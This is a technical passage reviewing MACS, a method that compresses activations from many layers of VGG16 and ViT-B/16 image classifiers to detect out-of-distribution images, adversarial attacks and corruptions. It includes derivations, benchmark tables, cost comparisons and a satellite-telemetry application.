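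The benchmark's main limitation for monitors that read internal layers is that all its feature-based scores use penultimate features, so it doesn't show what compression does at earlier layers. The features of a class are probably less tightly clustered around one mean at those layers, and no linear head has been trained to match them. The residual there could contain more of the useful signal or mostly irrelevant variation, and this could differ between blocks.

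## How does a monitor that compresses and combines 25 layers perform?

MACS (Multi-layer Analysis for Confidence Scoring) compresses activations from many depths of a network, rather than only those just before the head. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* and tested the same design on VGG16, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer. A "layer" here is a single linear or convolutional step. MACS reads the last 13 of VGG16's 16 layers. In ViT-B/16 it reads 25 layers: the two linear steps of the feed-forward network in each of the 12 blocks, plus the head.

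The researchers took a VGG16 and a ViT pretrained on ImageNet, replaced the last layer of each, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100. VGG16 then classified 77.0% of the test images correctly, and the ViT 86.6%.

### From activations to a map of class probabilities

For each layer, MACS projects the layer's input onto a few directions taken from the layer's weights. A Gaussian mixture model then groups that layer's compressed training vectors into clusters, each with its own mean and covariance matrix. The model assigns a new input a membership $m_i$ in each cluster $i$, and the memberships add up to 1.

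Clusters have no labels of their own, so the builder counts which classes they contain. If $U_{c,i}$ is the share of training images in cluster $i$ that belong to class $c$, the layer's estimate of the class probabilities is

$$g = Um .$$

Placing these estimates side by side gives a map $G$, which for the ViT has 100 rows (one per class) and 25 columns (one per layer). The builder also makes a typical map $P^c$ for each class. It is the sum of the maps of training images that the network classified correctly and with high confidence, rescaled so that each column adds up to 1. The score of a new input is the cosine similarity between its own map and the typical map of the predicted class $\hat y$:

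$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{c,\ell} P^{\hat y}_{c,\ell}\,G_{c,\ell}}{\lVert P^{\hat y}\rVert\,\lVert G\rVert}.$$

The score lies between 0 and 1, and a low value suggests an anomaly. Capelli and colleagues chose the number of directions and clusters at each layer to maximize how often the true class was among that layer's three most probable classes. This requires labelled normal images but no outlier examples.

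MACS resembles Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which also checks whether each layer supports the predicted label. But MACS replaces the stored training examples with clusters, and it allows for disagreement that is normal for a class. A doctoral thesis from the same research group, *Theory and Applications of Pervasive Signal Processing* (Manovi, 2026), gives the example of a sunflower photograph. Several layers of the ViT also gave some support to "bee", perhaps because bees and flowers often appear together. The typical sunflower map includes the same support for "bee", so the photograph still scored 0.9.

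Fitting separate clusters at each layer also avoids a problem that Meza De la Jara and colleagues encountered when they passed the outputs of early ViT layers through the final head, which was never trained on those outputs.

### An example with three classes and two layers

Suppose a classifier distinguishes cats, dogs and cars, and MACS monitors two layers. Layer 1 has two clusters of training images. The first is 50% cats, 40% dogs and 10% cars, and the second is 10% cats, 10% dogs and 80% cars. An ordinary photograph of a cat has memberships of 0.9 in the first cluster and 0.1 in the second, so the probability of "cat" at layer 1 is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46. The classifier labels all three inputs below as cats.

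| Map | Layer 1 (cat, dog, car) | Layer 2 (cat, dog, car) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical map for "cat" | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.10, 0.00 | – |
| Ordinary cat | 0.46, 0.37, 0.17 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Car altered by an attacker | 0.14, 0.13, 0.73 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Unfamiliar object | 0.30, 0.25, 0.45 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.74 |

A monitor that used only layer 2 couldn't tell the altered car from the ordinary cat, because their values there are identical. The unfamiliar object gets a low score for a different reason, since neither layer clearly supports any class.

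The cosine gives more weight to layers with sharper probabilities. The squares of the typical values add up to 0.82 in layer 2 but only 0.42 in layer 1. With 100 classes, the difference can be far larger. The squares in a uniform column add up to 0.01, and those in a column that gives one class a probability of 0.9 add up to at least 0.81. An early layer that can't yet separate the classes therefore has little influence unless a new input produces an unusually sharp column there. A few late layers may largely determine the MACS score, even though it uses 25.

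Memberships also do not measure how far an input lies from the training data. For example, if two equally common clusters on a line are centred at 0 and 10, each with a variance of 1, inputs at 10 and 100 both have a membership of almost exactly 1 in the second cluster. A Mahalanobis distance would distinguish these inputs, but MACS can detect the distant one only if results from other layers conflict with the prediction.

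### Directions from the weights

PCA finds its directions in the training activations, whereas MACS never looks at activations when it chooses directions. A layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$ computes $Wx+b$. If $A=[W\,|\,b]$ is the weight matrix with the constants as an extra column, and $\tilde x$ is the input with a 1 added at the end, the output is $A\tilde x$. The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits this matrix into separate channels:

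$$A = \sum_i \sigma_i\, p_i\, q_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0 .$$

The layer maps an input along direction $q_i$ to an output along direction $p_i$, scaled by $\sigma_i$. The directions $q_i$ are orthogonal. MACS keeps the $\kappa$ directions with the largest $\sigma_i$ and stores $v = Q_\kappa^{\top}\tilde x$, where the columns of $Q_\kappa$ are those directions.

This choice is the best one if the aim is to reconstruct the layer's output and the inputs are random in a particular way. Let $B$ be any matrix that compresses the input to $\kappa$ numbers, and $A'$ any matrix that turns those numbers back into an output. With $E = A'B^{\top}-A$, the average squared error is

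$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert E\tilde x\rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}\!\left(E\,S\,E^{\top}\right), \qquad S=\mathbb{E}[\tilde x\tilde x^{\top}].$$

If $S$ is the identity matrix, the error is the sum of the squared entries of $E$. The matrix $A'B^{\top}$ has rank at most $\kappa$, and by the Eckart–Young theorem, the closest such matrix to $A$ keeps the $\kappa$ largest singular values of $A$. The remaining error is the sum of the squares of the other singular values, $\sum_{i>\kappa}\sigma_i^2$.

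Capelli and colleagues state the condition as inputs with zero mean and unit variance, but the inputs must also be uncorrelated, or $S$ isn't the identity. In the earlier example of two values with a correlation of 0.9, each value has a variance of 1, but the variance is 1.9 along the direction in which both rise together and 0.1 along the direction in which they differ. Suppose a layer multiplies the first direction by 1 and the second by 1.2. The SVD of the weights keeps the second because its multiplier is larger, even though it contributes only 1.2² × 0.1 = 0.14 to the variance of the output and the first contributes 1.9. PCA would correctly keep the first. If the second multiplier were 10, the second direction would contribute 10, and PCA would be wrong to keep the first. The best directions depend on both the weights and the activations, and come from the SVD of $AS^{1/2}$.

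Real activations don't meet the condition. The inputs to most VGG16 layers have passed through a ReLU, so their means are above zero. In the ViT, layer normalization rescales the numbers within each token, but it doesn't give each feature a variance of 1 across images or remove correlations. The weights still have one practical advantage over PCA, which is that they are known exactly, so a small training sample can't distort the directions.

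A direction that has little effect on a layer's output may still reveal an anomaly. Manovi replaced the penultimate dense layer of a smaller network, VGG8b, with an approximation that kept 9 of 1,024 directions. Accuracy on ten classes fell by less than 0.1%, so the other 1,015 directions were almost irrelevant to classification, but this doesn't establish whether they were irrelevant to detection. In the ViT's head, at most 100 of the 769 directions affect the 100 logits, and MACS can keep only those that do. The rest include the kind of information that Wang and colleagues credited for the success of their residual score.

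Convolutional layers need an extra step because their weights don't form a single matrix of this kind. *Explaining Image Classification by Monitoring Layers activity* (Barrancos, 2025), which applies the method to the small network MobileNetV2, describes how to write the filter at every position of the image as one large matrix. For a layer with 512 input channels, 512 output channels and 14 by 14 maps, the matrix has 100,352 rows and as many columns, though most entries are zero.

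### Results on new images and attacks

The OOD images were scenes from Places365 and house numbers from the SVHN collection. For the attacks, Capelli and colleagues counted only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack and wrongly afterwards. DeepFool, which the earlier sections haven't covered, repeatedly estimates where the nearest class boundary lies and moves the image just across it. These are the AUROC values:

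| Anomalies | ViT-B/16, MACS | ViT-B/16, MSP | VGG16, MACS | VGG16, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 | 88% | 84% | 85% | 84% |
| SVHN | 90% | 90% | 81% | 82% |
| BIM | 85% | 56% | 78% | 51% |
| PGD | 87% | 55% | 79% | 50% |
| CW | 95% | 95% | 90% | 96% |
| DeepFool | 95% | 93% | 93% | 96% |

MACS is clearly better than MSP against BIM and PGD. Both attacks keep changing the image after the label has flipped, so the network ends up confident in the wrong class and a check for low confidence doesn't catch them. With the settings in these tests, CW and DeepFool stop when the wrong class is barely ahead. The resulting low confidence is easy to detect, and MACS has no advantage over MSP on VGG16.

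Manovi gives an example of such an attack on one image with the ViT. Confidence went from 1.00 to 0.9996 after PGD, while the score based on the layer maps fell from about 0.86 to 0.28.

For new classes, MACS has only a small gain over MSP on Places365, 4 points with the ViT and 1 point with VGG16, and no gain on SVHN with either network. It is also slightly worse than MSP at ranking the classifier's mistakes on CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 87% against 90% on the ViT and 83% against 87% on VGG16.

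Results are more favourable for blur, noise and other corruptions. Manovi measured AUROC on corrupted CIFAR-100 images at five levels of severity. With the ViT, the monitor's AUROC rose from 75% at the mildest level to 82% at the strongest, while MSP's rose from 65% to 76%.

The thesis and the paper describe essentially the same score on the same two networks, but their results differ. On the ViT, they differ by at most 4 points for the OOD images and attacks. On VGG16, Manovi's thesis reports 99% for BIM and 98% for PGD, about 20 points above the paper's figures, but its DeepFool result is 5 points below the paper's. Different settings for the attacks or the monitor could be responsible. Until someone explains these differences, the VGG16 results against attacks are only a rough guide.

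### Comparison with the Mahalanobis distance

According to its abstract, MACS outperforms the state of the art with a fraction of the computation. The paper's results with the Mahalanobis distance don't support this for every task. Capelli and colleagues tested Lee and colleagues' detector in three forms. The first uses only the penultimate features. The other two combine many layers, with weights that a regression learns from outlier examples. One takes these examples from the anomaly being tested, and the other takes them from a different anomaly. On the ViT, the detector uses the class token.

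| Anomalies, ViT-B/16 | Penultimate features | Many layers, matching outlier examples | Many layers, other outlier examples | MACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 | 97% | 99% | 3% | 88% |
| SVHN | 90% | 95% | 51% | 90% |
| BIM | 75% | 86% | 83% | 85% |
| PGD | 80% | 98% | 98% | 87% |
| CW | 74% | 60% | 57% | 95% |
| DeepFool | 87% | 98% | 97% | 95% |

With the penultimate features alone, the Mahalanobis distance beats MACS by 9 points on Places365 and equals it on SVHN. Computing the distance requires no outlier examples, so it counts as unsupervised, and the paper is wrong to rank MACS and an image-filtering method as consistently the best unsupervised methods in this test. On VGG16, both methods do beat the Mahalanobis distance, which has an AUROC of 69% on Places365 and 45% on SVHN. This difference is consistent with the earlier finding that the distance works much better on some pretrained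 ViTs than on convolutional networks.

Using many layers adds only 2 points on Places365, even when the regression was trained on examples of the same scenes. Capelli and colleagues conclude that the improvement for transformers hardly justifies the overhead. When the regression was trained on house numbers instead, the AUROC on Places365 fell to 3%, meaning the monitor nearly always ranked the scenes as more normal than the normal images.

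One possible cause is the sign of the regression weights. Suppose that at some layer, normal images have a distance of about 10, house numbers about 5 and scenes about 15. A regression trained with only house numbers as anomalies learns to give smaller distances higher anomaly scores, so it rates scenes as even more normal than the normal images. The actual distances may follow a different pattern.

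This failure may not always occur on the ViT. Manovi reports 87% on the same test for a Mahalanobis variant, but only 44% on VGG16, where the paper reports 99% for the version with other outlier examples. Manovi describes the variant as working without OOD supervision, so it might not be the same detector.

Using many layers helps more against attacks. Compared with using only the penultimate features, it raises the AUROC by about 11 points for BIM, 18 for PGD and 11 for DeepFool when the outlier examples come from the same attack as the test inputs. It lowers the AUROC by 14 points for CW, an exception to the paper's statement that the multi-layer version improves attack detection on both networks. Outlier examples from other attacks work nearly as well, but this test is easier than it sounds because BIM and PGD are closely related, and a monitor tested on one was also trained on examples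 from the other.

The experiments don't include an attacker who knows about MACS and tries to keep the map close to the typical one for the wrong class.

### One threshold for all anomalies

The kind of anomaly a deployed monitor will face isn't known in advance, so Capelli and colleagues set one threshold for each method and kept it for every test. At that threshold, 95% of correctly classified normal images pass. The table shows the share of anomalies wrongly accepted on ViT-B/16, so lower is better. Feature squeezing, the image-filtering method already mentioned, compares the classifier's output for the original image with its outputs for smoothed or coarsened copies.

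| Anomalies | MACS | MSP | Feature squeezing | Mahalanobis, penultimate features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 | 40% | 49% | 51% | 11% |
| SVHN | 34% | 34% | 20% | 55% |
| Four attacks, average | 39% | 50% | 36% | 65% |
| Five levels of corruption, average | 70% | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Average over all 11 tests | 53% | 60% | 57% | 68% |

MACS has the best overall average, and its worst single result (accepting 81% of anomalies, for the mildest corruption) is better than the worst result of any rival. But it still accepts more than half of the anomalies. Its lead depends on the corrupted images, which make up five of the 11 tests. Without them, feature squeezing accepts 36% of anomalies on average and MACS accepts 39%. On VGG16, the averages without corrupted images are 43% for feature squeezing and 54% for MACS.

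The paper also tests the many-layer Mahalanobis detector, which accepts 91% of the anomalies on the ViT. In this comparison, the detector's regression had learned to separate correct from incorrect classifications of normal images, which is a different task from detecting OOD images or attacks. The result is evidence against using such a regression for every task, but it doesn't show how an unsupervised combination of the same distances, such as an equally weighted sum, would perform.

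### Running cost

Capelli and colleagues measured the time each monitor adds per image on an H100 graphics processor, as a multiple of the classifier's own running time.

| Monitor | VGG16 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| MACS | 2.8 | 0.95 |
| Mahalanobis, penultimate features | 1.2 | 0.06 |
| Mahalanobis, many layers | 25 | 47 |
| Feature squeezing | 290 | 180 |
| DOC, a score from the class probabilities | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

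Running MACS on the ViT therefore takes almost as long as running the classifier, which nearly doubles the total time. MACS has about a fiftieth of the overhead of the many-layer Mahalanobis detector, but about 16 times that of the Mahalanobis distance on the penultimate features, which detects Places365 better. The abstract's "fraction" is therefore accurate only when MACS is compared with the high-overhead detectors.

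Much of the many-layer detector's running time comes from input pre-processing, which requires a backward pass through the network for each image. The version for the ViT's penultimate features skips this step. If every additional layer took as long as that one does, 25 layers without pre-processing would take about 1.5 times as long as the classifier, which is close to the time MACS takes.

The projection onto the weights' directions accounts for about 90% of MACS's overhead on VGG16 and 60% on the ViT. Convolutional layers add more overhead because their activations are larger. In Manovi's example, a convolutional activation has 512 × 7 × 7 = 25,088 values, compared with 768 for a ViT vector.

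A faster implementation seems possible on the ViT. Projecting one token onto 100 directions at each of the 24 feed-forward layers takes about 4.6 million multiplications, while the ViT needs roughly 17 billion to process an image. If MACS reads only one token per layer, most of the measured time must come from other operations, such as moving data or starting many small operations. Decomposing the weights and clustering can take much longer, but they happen only once.

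### Compression and depth remain untested separately

Capelli and colleagues did not run MACS without compression or with fewer layers, so their results can't show whether the weights' directions are better than PCA or random directions, or whether 25 layers are better than five. The comparison with the Mahalanobis distance on the penultimate features doesn't resolve either question, because the two monitors differ in layers, compression and score.

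The head is one of the 25 layers, and the paper acknowledges that it influences the results. MACS's high AUROC on CW and DeepFool could come largely from the head, since the class probabilities alone already detect both. The results on BIM and PGD are better evidence for reading activations, but the Mahalanobis distance on the ViT's penultimate features also reaches 75% and 80% on these attacks. Part of the advantage over MSP may therefore come from using features instead of output probabilities, and not from using many layers.

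Manovi suggests monitoring only some layers or filters to save time and memory, and expects little loss in sensitivity. Comparing MACS on the head alone, on the last few blocks and on all 25 layers would also show how much the early blocks contribute. Replacing the weights' directions with the same number of PCA directions would test the compression.

### Anomalies in satellite telemetry

The same group has applied the method to satellites, where computing power is scarce and engineers want to know what kind of fault has occurred. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2026) uses measurements from the four reaction wheels that control a satellite's orientation. Each wheel supplies four series, so a window of 16 time steps contains 16 × 16 values.

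The detector is a convolutional autoencoder, a network that compresses each window to 256 numbers and then reconstructs it. A window with a high reconstruction error counts as an anomaly. The detector's AUROC was between 97% and 100% on five kinds of artificial fault, including added noise, spikes and constant offsets. These faults were as strong as the signal, so the results may not extend to faint or slowly developing ones.

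The method uses the compressed activations only after an alarm, to describe the fault. It takes the input to the dense layer that produces the 256 numbers, reduces it to 50 directions and forms 50 clusters. Each cluster's labels are the kinds of artificial fault that fall into it, or the wheel those faults affect, rather than image classes. The labels therefore depend on sample anomalies, unlike the maps in MACS.

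When a fault affected all the channels, the clusters separated the fault types well, except that a fault altering the signal's spectrum overlapped with noise and steps. When only one wheel was affected, noise was again hard to tell from the spectral fault, and offsets were hard to tell from steps. The method correctly located spikes and noise, whichever of the four wheels was affected. For the other faults, it tended to pick the first wheel, which Capelli and colleagues interpret as a bias in the autoencoder.

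They also ran it on a real anomaly that experts had found in the telemetry. The clusters indicated an offset or a step, and the measurements showed such a shift. One layer's compressed activations can thus retain information about the kind of fault and sometimes its location. The study didn't use a transformer or combine layers, so it can't provide the evidence missing for MACS.

Manovi also proposes a use in spacecraft, where a second score would check the detector itself. The system would raise an alarm only if the anomaly score is high and the second score, possibly computed from the detector's internal activations, indicates that the detector is reliable on this input. If the detector reports an anomaly but the second score is low, the system would record detailed data and leave major corrective action to staff on the ground. In the group's earlier tests, autoencoder detectors ran fast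 enough on the GR740, a radiation-tolerant processor for space missions. These detectors are much smaller than a ViT-B/16, and the tests did not include a monitor that reads 25 layers.
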